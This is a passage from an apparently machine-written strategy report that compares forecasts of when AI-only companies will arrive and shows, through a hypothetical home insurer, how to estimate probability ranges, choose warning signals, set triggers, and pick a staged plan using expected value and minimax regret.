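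This milestone requires more skill than an AI-only firm needs, because a bookkeeping service can do well without matching the best tenth of bookkeepers. But it is too lenient on cost and coverage. An agent that cost five times as much as a clerk would be no use to a rival that competes on price, and the last 10% of the work might include a task the firm can't do without.

Jason Lee also described a forecast in the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. In October the report predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, or artificial general intelligence, so nobody can score the prediction. Benaich does check his old forecasts. Of the previous year's ten, two came true, five partly did and three failed.

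### Why "all tasks" and "all occupations" get such different dates

AI researchers in a large 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation.

Both survey questions were about capability, so the 69 years between the two milestones do not measure an adoption lag. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, defined the full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) incorrectly describes this later milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which could lead a leader to mistake the gap for an adoption lag.

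If the questions are taken literally, the date for every occupation should be no later than the date for every task, because occupations consist of tasks. Different participants answered the two questions, so the contradiction is mostly between different people's answers. The wording probably made them think of different things. "Every task" may suggest a series of tests that a clever machine could pass, while "every occupation" brings to mind surgeons, plumbers and judges. Some researchers may also have begun predicting what society would allow instead of what machines could do.

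The two sets of answers are much closer at the early end. Researchers gave a 10% chance that AI could do every task by 2027 and the same chance that it could do every occupation by 2037, a gap of ten years compared with 69 between the medians. The medians are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they moved 13 years earlier for all tasks and 48 years earlier for all occupations.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends a summary that combines both questions and gives a range instead of a median, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range reflects the researchers' beliefs more fairly, but it is still a poor capability date for one industry because a marketing agency, for example, doesn't need AI that can perform surgery. The survey is also more than three years old. Its participants gave at least even odds that AI would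 be able to build a payment-processing website by 2028, which current agents can probably already do.

### Forecasts about companies

Forecasts that mention companies have different problems, though they seem more useful. By December 2024, 17 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered *When will the first company with a market cap above the given*, a question about when an AI chief executive would openly run a company above a given market value. Their median was October 2054, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2033 to 2087. That is very few people, and they answered two years ago. A big company could also qualify with 50,000 human employees, while a small AI-only firm might never reach the required value.

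In November 2025, 60 forecasters gave a 6% chance that a company with one employee would be worth $1 billion before 2030 (Metaculus, *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation*, 2025). That estimate now looks low given Medvi's sales, but Medvi also shows that a tiny payroll is weak evidence that a firm is AI-only.

One published scenario describes the change in more detail, as a history written in 2041. The first fully automated corporations appear in 2032 but are mostly gimmicks, with human boards that act somewhat like managers. Automated management then spreads quickly. Many firms keep people for physical work until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s, and by 2041 AI essentially runs most new companies. The author didn't offer this as a prediction, and it is mainly useful as a reminder that the first AI-only firm could appear years before one that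 matters to competitors.

Economists expect slower effects across the whole economy. Even if AI progresses rapidly, their median forecast is that 55% of American adults will be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025, according to figures in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. AI-only firms could still take over a few industries completely under this forecast, so it isn't evidence that any particular company is safe.

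| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Method | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI replaces programmers at a leading AI company | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Time-horizon trend and judgement | Work other than coding |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | The same | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | Uplift, revenue, time horizons and judgement | Deliberate slowdowns |
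| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Several models, based largely on METR's Anthropic study | Deliberate slowdowns and adoption |
| METR, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | Median of 2032 | Simulation with eight parameters | The last 1%, and other industries |
| Mertens and colleagues, July 2026 | 88% to 97% success on most text-based tasks | 2030 | Trend in workers' ratings | Whole jobs and high quality |
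| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI beats top experts at 90% of non-physical work | Median of 2050 | Panel of experts and forecasters | Physical work and adoption |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | AI can do every task | Median of 2047 | Survey | Adoption |
| The same survey | AI can do every occupation | Median of 2116 | Survey | Adoption |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | An AI openly runs a large company | Median of 2054 | 17 forecasters | Whether people still do the work |
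| Metaculus, November 2025 | A one-employee company is worth $1 billion | 6% chance before 2030 | 60 forecasters | Contractors and profit |
| Scenario told from 2041 | First fully automated corporations, mostly gimmicks | 2032 | Fiction | Any estimate of probability |

No row gives an arrival date for an AI-only firm in a particular industry. The first eight are about capability. The last three involve real companies, so they include some adoption, but none requires a firm to take customers from competitors on a large scale.

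### What Cotra and Lee disagree about

Even careful people easily confuse capability with adoption. A diagram of the AI jobs debate from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts "AI Capabilities and Diffusion" under the single question of when AI will complete many work tasks reliably. Someone who expected capable AI in 2028 but slow adoption would have no obvious place on the diagram.

The debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is easier to analyze. They discussed "self-sufficient AI", which would control enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to keep growing even if every human died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he sees less than a 10% chance that it arrives in the next 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never does.

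Much of their disagreement is about capability. Humanoid robots exist but aren't very useful, and Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. Lee also blames the robots' bodies. A robot can dance, but it struggles to pick something up without crushing it, because its hands have nothing like a human's sense of touch.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thought the world might take decades to restart its computer-chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished and only the machines and textbooks remained. Cotra expects that developers will train AI on the unwritten knowledge because it is valuable, and that future AI will be better at working things out by trial and error.

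The rest of the dispute is about adoption. Lee's best example is Starship's wheeled delivery robot, which brings people lunch at four miles an hour. When he saw it six years earlier, it seemed to work well, and he expected such robots to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profit margins slowed their spread. He thinks going from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take another 10 to 20 years.

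Cotra would extend the production trend, as people do for solar panels and batteries. If makers built their first 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled output annually, they would reach a total of 10 million in about ten years and 100 million in just over 13. Cotra's date is easier to defend, then, if AI needs millions of robots than if it needs hundreds of millions. Lee doubts that production will grow so smoothly, because a specialised robot with a person to load it is often cheaper than a humanoid.

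For an office business, the two forecasts are much closer than their dates suggest. Lee thinks AI could make all of a society's high-level decisions, with people following its instructions through earpieces, a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. An AI-only insurer would need few robots, so Lee's 50-year forecast gives a home insurer little reason to relax. His arguments are more relevant to a café or a removals company.

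### What older forecasts got wrong

People predicted machine-run companies long before AI agents existed. In his 1960 essay *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, looked ahead to 1985. He expected that, in much less than 25 years, machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation, but he was wrong by decades.

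But Simon expected the company of 1985 to be a highly automated mixture of people and machines, not a company without people. He argued that firms would keep employing people wherever machines had the smallest advantage over them, including in work that needs flexible use of eyes, hands and legs. His economic argument has held up better than his date, which shows that someone can understand the difference between capability and adoption and still badly misjudge capability.

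Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders expected progress slightly too soon, and things they expected in six months typically took six to 18.

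That makes the superforecasters' caution about the next few years less reassuring. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while specialists in AI forecasting gave 20%.

Todd's finding also suggests a rough correction for company forecasts. In March 2025 Anthropic expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical of that forecast. If such AI took three times as long as Anthropic expected, it could arrive as late as about 2030. This correction applies a rule for short forecasts to a period of several years, and 18 months is a short time to test it, but it is far smaller than the correction Simon's forecast needed.

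The history of electricity is a better guide to the adoption lag. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left everything else as it was, which gained them little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings.

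Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900. Their share passed half around 1920. In his 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David explained that owners had little reason to scrap old factories that still made money, so layouts designed for electric motors spread mainly as companies built new factories.

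An established insurer resembles the old factory because its software, contracts and departments were designed around people, while an AI-only rival would be more like a new factory. The rival can also rent computing and copy its software in minutes, so 40 years would be far too long an estimate of the lag for most digital businesses. Where a rival needs a licence, capital and years of claims records, a lag of ten years is quite possible.

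### Working out a range

Suppose the leaders of a home insurer meet at the end of 2026. They first agree to estimate when a rival might sell ordinary home insurance on a large scale, with no people deciding claims or setting prices. Then they choose odds for the capability date and the adoption lag. All the figures are invented.

They give a 30% chance to a capability date of 2029, which is slightly later than the AI Futures Project's fast forecasts to allow extra time for agents to become reliable. They give 40% to 2033, because it is soon after the date from METR's simpler model, and 20% to 2040, in case progress slows. The remaining 10% covers dates after 2045 and the possibility that AI never becomes reliable enough.

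For the lag, they give two years a 30% chance, five years 50% and ten years 20%. They multiply the odds for each combination:

| Capability date | Two-year lag (30%) | Five-year lag (50%) | Ten-year lag (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 (30%) | 2031: 9% | 2034: 15% | 2039: 6% |
| 2033 (40%) | 2035: 12% | 2038: 20% | 2043: 8% |
| 2040 (20%) | 2042: 6% | 2045: 10% | 2050: 4% |
| After 2045 (10%) | After 2047: 3% | After 2050: 5% | After 2055: 2% |

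They find the chance of arrival by a given year by adding the probabilities in every cell with that date or an earlier one. Only one combination gives a date by 2031, five years away, so the chance by then is 9%. The chance by 2036 is 9% + 15% + 12% = 36%. Two more combinations bring it to 62% by 2041.

The median is 2038, the same year the leaders would get by adding the most likely lag to the most likely capability date. But if they planned only for 2038, they would ignore a 36% chance that the rival arrives at least two years earlier and a 38% chance that it arrives after 2041.

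A software business faces fewer obstacles, so its leaders might give the same three lags odds of 60%, 30% and 10%. The chance of arrival is then 18% by 2031, 51% by 2036 and 66% by 2041. Putting more weight on the shorter lags doubles the chance by 2031 but adds only four percentage points by 2041, when most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether AI is capable enough. A real software business should probably choose earlier capability dates too, since agents are better at coding than at most other work.

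### If capable AI also shortens the lag

Multiplying the odds assumes that the lag is the same whether capable AI arrives in 2029 or 2040, but it may differ. AI good enough to run an insurer could also prepare its licence applications, move customers' records and design products that regulators find easy to approve. If capability came early because AI was speeding up its own development, agents might also improve rapidly during the lag.

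If the home insurer's leaders apply the software business's shorter lags only to the 2029 date, the chance of arrival by 2031 doubles to 18%, but the chance by 2036 rises only from 36% to 39%. The chance by 2041 stays at 62%, because a rival that becomes possible in 2029 would arrive by then even with a ten-year lag.

Early arrival could instead lengthen the lag. If capable AI came as a surprise in 2029, regulators and insurers would have had little time to prepare, and a frightened public might demand new restrictions. The leaders could represent this by changing the lag odds for 2029 to 10%, 40% and 50%. The chance by 2031 then falls to 3%, and the chance by 2036 to 27%.

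They should also test what happens if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. In this version, they assign a 50% probability to a capability date of 2027, 20% to 2029, and 10% each to 2033, 2040 and after 2045, and keep the original lags.

| Assumptions, all invented | By 2031 | By 2036 | By 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home insurer, original odds | 9% | 36% | 62% |
| Software business, shorter lags | 18% | 51% | 66% |
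| Home insurer, shorter lags if capability comes in 2029 | 18% | 39% | 62% |
| Home insurer, longer lags if capability comes in 2029 | 3% | 27% | 62% |
| Home insurer, every lag cut to two years | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Home insurer, 50% chance of capability in 2027 | 21% | 59% | 78% |

The leaders can combine the first and last rows instead of choosing between them. If they give the 2027 version one-third of the weight and the original two-thirds, the chances become 13%, 44% and 67%. Nobody can say that one-third is the right weight, so this is still deep uncertainty, and the percentages only help make people's assumptions visible. If one executive puts the chance by 2031 at 5% and another puts it at 25%, they can find out whether they disagree about the AI or about the regulator.

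Small differences in the table aren't worth arguing about. The estimate for 2041 varies fairly little under very different assumptions, from 62% to 78%. The estimate for 2031 varies more, from 3% to 30%, so the insurer's leaders should focus mostly on the next five years, where better information could change their plans the most.

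## Choosing signals and deciding in advance what they trigger

To narrow their estimates for the next five years, the home insurer's leaders have to decide which news to act on. A signal is an observable fact that is more likely if the arrival date is early than if it is late, or the reverse. Possible signals appear in AI news every week, and most deserve no response. A company needs a short list of signals, chosen in advance, with an action attached to each, because a management team that first discusses a signal after it has appeared can always find a reason to wait.

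### Three tests for a signal

A signal is useful if it is much more likely in one future than in another. Record sales at an AI company are not useful, because they are likely whether AI-only insurers arrive in 2031 or 2050. A better signal would be the first licence for an insurer with no human claims staff.

The signal also has to appear early enough for the firm to respond:

spare time = time from signal to damage − time to notice − time to decide − time to act

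Suppose a home insurer needs three months to notice a change, two to decide and 18 to launch a cheaper product, which is 23 months in total. If it starts this process when a new rival applies for a licence, 30 months before the rival takes many customers, it will have seven months to spare. If it waits until the rival cuts its prices, with only nine months left, it will be 14 months late.

The last test is whether people with something to sell can easily fake the signal. The total for payments made by AI agents is a popular measure that does badly on this test. On Base, a blockchain, it has passed 138 million, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported this as evidence that the field was maturing rapidly. A month earlier, Adams (2026), in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?*, had reported that volume on the x402 payment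 system had fallen 93% in 2026. Both figures can be right, because a running total never falls, even when the volume of new payments does.

The payments are also tiny. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* gives a similar count, about 137 million, worth $44.1 million in total. That averages 32 cents each, and the total is about a ninth of Medvi's 2025 sales. The researchers who counted the payments found that totals alone are weak evidence that anyone delivered a service. A company could inflate them by repeatedly passing the same few dollars between two of its own accounts. The bank statements an auditor would ask for are much harder to fake.

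### Working out how much a signal should change the estimate

The home insurer's leaders start from their estimate of a 36% chance that an AI-only rival arrives within ten years. For each signal, they then estimate how likely they would be to see it if the rival arrives early (within those ten years) and if it arrives late.

Take an AI-run business that stays profitable for twelve months without human operating decisions. The leaders judge that they have a 60% chance of seeing one by the end of 2029 if arrival is early, and a 15% chance if it is late. These figures are invented, like the others in this example. If such a business appears, the new estimate is:

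(0.36 × 0.60) ÷ (0.36 × 0.60 + 0.64 × 0.15) = 0.216 ÷ 0.312 = 69%

Now take a product launch that claims full autonomy. Companies make this claim so often that the leaders put its chance at 95% if arrival is early and 90% if it is late:

(0.36 × 0.95) ÷ (0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × 0.90) = 0.342 ÷ 0.918 = 37%

The launch may get far more press coverage than the profitable business, but it should move the estimate by only one percentage point.

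The leaders should also revise their estimate if 2029 ends without a profitable business of this kind. They gave that outcome a 40% chance if arrival is early and an 85% chance if it is late, so their estimate of early arrival should fall to 21%. A signal needs an end date because, without one, the leaders could raise their estimate when supporting evidence appeared and never lower it when none did.

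The estimate depends heavily on the two judgements. If one executive thinks such a business has a 30% chance of appearing even when arrival is late, the estimate rises only to 53%. Executives should therefore write down their figures separately, before they discuss them and before any signal appears.

Cotra and Lee did something similar for self-sufficient AI. Although their median dates were decades apart, both wanted to watch how humanoid robots develop. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even ones with poor hands, would suggest he was wrong. Cotra said that a lack of progress in general-purpose robotics would push back her dates for that route. They also found a possible outcome that they would interpret differently, and such disagreements are much easier to discover before a budget depends on them. If robots improved quickly but companies built few humanoids, Lee would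 conclude that people were still essential, while Cotra would look at whether specialised robots were taking over the work instead.

Leaders should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a second profitable business appeared and had nothing in common with the first, the same calculation would raise the estimate from 69% to 90%. But if it used the same AI model and platform, leaders might expect it to succeed, given the first success, 80% of the time if arrival is early and 60% if it is late. The estimate would then rise only to 75%. This matters because Andon has run or equipped most of the trials of AI-run businesses so far.

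### Evidence from new firms

The number of human interventions per sale is probably the best single measure of how close an AI-run business is to running without people, but there is almost no public data on it. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) found that nobody yet collects comparable worldwide figures from firms on the tasks they delegate to AI and how often people override it. A company can gather this data itself by testing agents on its own work and requiring its software suppliers to report every intervention.

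The count should include reminders as well as corrections, and it should separate different kinds of decision. When Andon's café needed a barista, the agent posted the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers by itself, according to Fortune (2026). But Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, cites the dismissal of a worker at Andon's shop as an example of how agents struggle to act unless somebody prompts them. An average over both decisions would hide the fact that dismissal still needs a person.

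Tuutti reported that AI usage cost 100% or more of revenue on many days at Andon's café. A home insurer could hardly compete if it spent even a fifth of its premiums on AI. A fall in this share isn't always good evidence, because an AI company may be selling usage below cost to win customers and could raise the price later.

Revenue per employee is easier to find but also easier to misread. According to Quartz's *Startups are ditching workers for AI*, the coding tool Cursor had reached $500 million in annual recurring revenue by June 2025 with fewer than 50 workers, or over $10 million per worker. But the investment firm Blossom Capital had seen fast-growing AI software companies lose 10% to 20% of their customers every month. At 15% a month, a company would keep only 14% of its current customers after a year. The investor Jamin Ball called such income an "experimental run rate", because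 companies try many AI tools without committing to any. Contractors can also distort revenue per employee, as they did at Medvi.

Prices in the firm's own market matter more than any of these, because customers respond to them directly. In most US states home insurers must file their rates with a regulator, and the public can usually read the filings. An insurer can also request rivals' quotes on the same sample of homes every month. But prices are a late signal, and a new rival may offer a discount for a few months and then withdraw it.

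### Insurance terms and company law

Liability insurers are good judges of AI-run firms because they lose their own money if they are wrong. Once a year, a company can ask its broker what liability cover would cost for a business run by AI agents, and which claims the policy would exclude, since a cheap policy may cover very little. If two large insurers offered such a business ordinary terms, that would be stronger evidence that AI-run firms are viable than many product launches.

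Changes in company law give the longest warning, since a bill has to pass and officials have to write the rules before anyone can use the new law. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because an AI-only firm can already trade with a human signatory. Delaware's draft would make such firms more convenient without making their agents any better. The first insurance licence for an AI-managed company would be a more significant signal than the law allowing it to exist.

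### Signs that the date is moving later

Leaders may see bad news for the AI industry as a reason to stop preparing. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres.

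A fall in AI companies' shares could delay capable agents by making it harder for the companies to raise money. But shares also fall when progress continues and profits disappoint, and spare data centres could make AI cheaper for new rivals. Suppose the home insurer's leaders put the chance of such a fall at 30% if arrival is early and 40% if it is late. After a fall, their ten-year estimate would drop from 36% to 30%, which would change few decisions. Share prices can also recover within days. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price of $83 in late November and were at $98.85 on November 30, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

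Actual spending on computing is a better measure because companies plan it long in advance. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter ended before chip stocks fell, so figures for the next two quarters will be more informative.

Deliberate slowdowns are the other main reason to expect delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would include outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself, although he still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. He recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and postponed training its next model from November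 to January (The Straits Times).

The length of the wait makes a big difference. If AI needs five more generations of models before it can run an insurer, a 14-day wait for each would delay arrival by at most ten weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by at most ten to 15 months. The delay could be shorter because older models can keep helping during the wait. A delay of about a year would remove the home insurer's 9% chance of arrival by 2031 but leave its chance by 2036 at 36%.

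One company's promise also does little if its competitors carry on. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in the US, though that could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so a bill that passes Congress might still not become law. Leaders should wait for a binding rule that covers all the leading AI companies before they plan for much delay.

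A serious incident could bring such a rule quickly. The harm itself is hard to track. Between June and September 2026, when people were very worried about AI-assisted attacks, polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. What officials do after an incident is a more useful signal. If an insurance regulator ordered companies to stop letting agents decide claims, the order would delay both AI-only insurers and any established insurer that had started using agents.

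Growth in the capacity to run agents is an ambiguous signal of when AI-only firms will arrive. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculated that the chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Slow construction of data centres could delay the use of some of those chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for computing power seems to be growing much faster than supply.

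If demand for AI keeps growing faster than supply, the price of using it may rise and make AI-only firms less competitive for a while. A home insurer can track this price without having to forecast it. Every quarter, it can have an AI agent process the same 100 old claims to the same standard of accuracy and record the bill.

### Ten signals for a home insurer

The latest values below are real, but the thresholds and warning times are invented for the hypothetical insurer. Warning time runs from when a signal crosses its threshold until the insurer starts to lose many customers. The last three signals would suggest a later date, so for them warning time means the extra time the insurer might gain.

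| Signal | Latest value | Threshold | Warning time | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human interventions per sale | No reliable public figure | Fewer than one per 1,000 sales for six months | Two to three years | Staff stop recording the help they give |
| AI usage cost as a share of revenue | 100% or more on many days at Andon's café | Below 10% for a year at a service business | Two years | The AI company is selling below cost |
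| Liability insurance terms | Some insurers exclude AI, others cover it | Two large insurers offer ordinary terms to an AI-run firm | Two to three years | The policy has too many exclusions |
| Company law | No legislator had introduced Delaware's draft by November 19, 2026 | A state licenses an AI-managed insurer | Two to four years | The licence covers one small product |
| Agent payments | About 137 million on Base, worth $44 million | $1 billion a year, with proof of delivery | Three years | Companies pay themselves |
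| Revenue per employee at new entrants | Over $10 million at Cursor in June 2025 | Over $10 million at a new insurer, counting contractors | One to two years | Customers soon leave |
| Entrants' prices | The insurer must collect them | 10% lower for the same homes | 18 months | A temporary discount |
| Capacity to run agents | Up 4.6 times in a year | The bill for 100 standard claims rises for two quarters | Six months to two years gained | One supplier raises its price |
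| AI investment | Chip stocks down a quarter in two months | Three leading AI companies cut computing spending for two quarters | One to two years gained | Chips get cheaper, so companies spend less on them |
| Slowdowns after incidents or by law | A 14-day wait at Anthropic, but no US law | A binding 60-day wait for all leading companies | Up to about a year gained | A law with broad exemptions |

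An insurer with little time could begin by tracking interventions, insurance terms and prices. Agent payments are the weakest of the ten signals until someone can match them to deliveries. A marketing agency would need a different list, with shorter warning times and no row for licences.

### Writing a trigger

A trigger is a threshold set in advance for a signal. When the signal reaches it, a named action starts. Many companies have only a vague version, such as a promise to "respond decisively if AI-native competitors become a serious threat". Nobody can tell when that condition has been met, or who should then do what.

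A complete trigger has six parts. This one is for the same hypothetical insurer:

| Part | What the insurer writes down |
|---|---|
| Threshold | An insurer that began selling home cover after 2025 offers prices at least 10% lower in two states, in two monthly checks in a row |
| Data source | Quotes for a fixed sample of 200 homes, checked against the rates filed with state regulators |
| Owner | The head of pricing |
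| Action | Launch a simple home policy in one state, with agents settling small claims |
| Budget | $3 million, which the board has already approved |
| Deadline | Work starts within two weeks, and the policy goes on sale within nine months |

The 10% threshold comes from the earlier example of an insurer with three employees, which could charge $14.40 less per $100 of premium. A gap of 10% would therefore appear before the rival had passed on all its savings. The fixed sample stops the rival from looking cheap merely because it sells to people with newer houses. If the rival refuses to quote for 120 of the 200 homes, the head of pricing should record that too, since the refusals show which customers are at risk.

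One person is responsible for the trigger because a committee could spend months debating whether crossing the threshold really counts. The head of pricing can check the numbers but can't change the threshold after seeing them. The board approves the money in advance because a second vote would give executives who disliked the project another chance to delay it.

The timing also passes the earlier test. Two monthly checks take up to two months, starting work takes two weeks and the launch takes nine months, so the insurer needs 11 and a half months. With 18 months of warning, it has six and a half to spare.

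### When a false alarm costs less than a late response

A lower threshold catches more real rivals in time but also goes off more often for no good reason. The right level depends on what each mistake costs. If a false alarm costs F and a late response costs L, the company should act once the chance that the alarm is real is greater than:

F ÷ (F + L)

Suppose a false alarm wastes the $3 million budget and a late response costs $60 million in lost business. The insurer should then act if the chance that the alarm is real is at least about 5%. If the action cost $30 million instead, that threshold would rise to 33%.

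To choose a price gap, the leaders estimate how often each possible threshold would produce either mistake. They use their 9% chance that a serious rival arrives within five years. For a gap of 10%, they expect a false alarm 25% of the time if no such rival is coming, and a late response 20% of the time if one is. The expected cost with the $3 million action is:

0.91 × 0.25 × $3 million + 0.09 × 0.20 × $60 million = $1.8 million

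| Price gap that starts the action | Chance of a false alarm if no serious rival is coming | Chance of a late response if one is | Expected cost, $3 million action | Expected cost, $30 million action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 5% | $1.9 million | $16.7 million |
| 10% | 25% | 20% | $1.8 million | $7.9 million |
| 20% | 5% | 60% | $3.4 million | $4.6 million |

For the cheap action, a gap of 10% is a slightly better trigger than 5% and a much better one than 20%. About three in four alarms at 10% would be false, but the insurer would still be right to act on them. For the expensive action, it should wait for a gap of 20%. The same signal can therefore trigger a small project at 10% and a large one at 20%.

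The leaders should tell staff in advance that most alarms will be false. Otherwise the head of pricing may feel embarrassed after the second or third one and raise the threshold shortly before a real rival appears. If false alarms wear people out, the leaders can add that cost to F and recalculate.

Signals of delay need stricter thresholds because an insurer that stops preparing after a false one may respond late to a real rival. Ignoring a true one only means spending some money sooner than necessary. The insurer could reasonably start a $3 million project based on two months of price quotes, but wait until a binding slowdown has taken effect before postponing one.

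## Choosing a plan that holds up for early and late dates

A board can approve a $3 million trial on weak evidence, but rebuilding a whole company around AI agents costs far more and is hard to undo. The best time to rebuild depends on when AI-only firms will arrive, which nobody knows.

The plan that does best for the most likely date may do terribly if that date is wrong. Planners who face deep uncertainty often look instead for a robust plan, one that does acceptably across many plausible futures even if it is the best in none.

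### Three plans and three dates

Suppose the home insurer's leaders consider three cases. An AI-only rival arrives early (by 2031), in the middle (2032 to 2036) or late (after 2036 or never). They have three plans to choose from:

- **Hold:** carry on as now and respond when a rival appears.
- **Rebuild now:** redesign the whole business around agents immediately.
- **Stage the investment:** start with small projects and use triggers to decide when to spend more.

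For each combination, they estimate the total effect on the company in millions of dollars, including the cost of the plan and any business lost to the rival. All the figures are invented. Regret, shown in brackets, is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | −300 (220) | −120 (60) | −20 (0) | 220 |
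| Rebuild now | −80 (0) | −100 (40) | −130 (110) | 110 |
| Stage the investment | −130 (50) | −60 (0) | −30 (10) | 50 |

If the rival arrives early, for example, the best plan is to rebuild now, which loses 80. Holding loses 300, so its regret is 220. Staging is the best plan only in the middle case, but its regret never exceeds 50. A board that wanted to minimize its largest regret would choose staging. This rule, called minimax regret, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who considered it practical for people who are vague about the odds.

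The leaders do have rough odds, from their earlier estimate of the date range: 9% for early, 27% for middle and 64% for late. They can use these to calculate an expected result for each plan:

- Hold: 0.09 × (−300) + 0.27 × (−120) + 0.64 × (−20) = −72
- Rebuild now: 0.09 × (−80) + 0.27 × (−100) + 0.64 × (−130) = −117
- Stage: 0.09 × (−130) + 0.27 × (−60) + 0.64 × (−30) = −47

Staging is again the best plan, but the order of the other two is reversed. Holding has the largest regret but a better expected result than rebuilding. An executive who fears the worst case and one who trusts the odds could therefore disagree about those two plans, but both should prefer staging.

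The leaders can also work out how wrong their odds would have to be to change the decision. Compared with staging, rebuilding now is 50 better in the early case, 40 worse in the middle and 100 worse in the late case. If the middle and late cases keep their ratio of 27 to 64, rebuilding is on average 82 worse when the rival doesn't arrive early. If p is the chance of an early arrival, the two plans are equal when:

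50 × p = 82 × (1 − p), so p = 62%

Rebuilding now is therefore better only if an early arrival is more than about 62% likely, almost seven times the leaders' estimate. By the same method, holding is better than staging only if a late arrival is more than about 90% likely. Two executives who put the chance of an early arrival at 5% and 40% could still agree on what to do.

### If the triggers fire too late

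Staging depends on the company noticing the rival and acting in time. If the triggers fire too late and staging loses 260 in the early case instead of 130, its largest regret rises to 180. Rebuilding then has the smallest maximum regret of the plans, at 110. Staging still has the best expected result, at −59, because the leaders consider an early arrival unlikely. But rebuilding would have a better expected result than staging if the chance of early arrival were above 31%, down from 62% when the triggers fire in time.

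The leaders can repeat the calculation with the other sets of odds they considered for a home insurer:

| Odds (early, middle, late) | Hold | Rebuild now | Stage | Stage, late triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 9%, 27%, 64% | −72 | −117 | −47 | −59 |
| Shorter lags if capability comes in 2029: 18%, 21%, 61% | −91 | −115 | −54 | −78 |
| Longer lags if capability comes in 2029: 3%, 24%, 73% | −52 | −121 | −40 | −44 |
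| Every lag cut to two years: 30%, 40%, 30% | −144 | −103 | −72 | −111 |
| 50% chance of capability in 2027: 21%, 38%, 41% | −117 | −108 | −62 | −90 |

Staging has the best expected result in every row when the triggers work. If they fire late, it does slightly worse than another plan, but only in the row where every lag is two years.

Late triggers cost the insurer an extra $130 million in the early case. That case has a 9% chance of happening, so the expected cost is $11.7 million. If the triggers would otherwise certainly be late, the insurer could justify spending almost that much to make them reliable, which is enough for a lot of price monitoring and a few rehearsals.

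### Whether to use probabilities at all

With late triggers, rebuilding now is the better plan under minimax regret, but staging has the better expected result. Choosing between these criteria means taking a side in a long dispute over whether to use probabilities when uncertainty is this deep.

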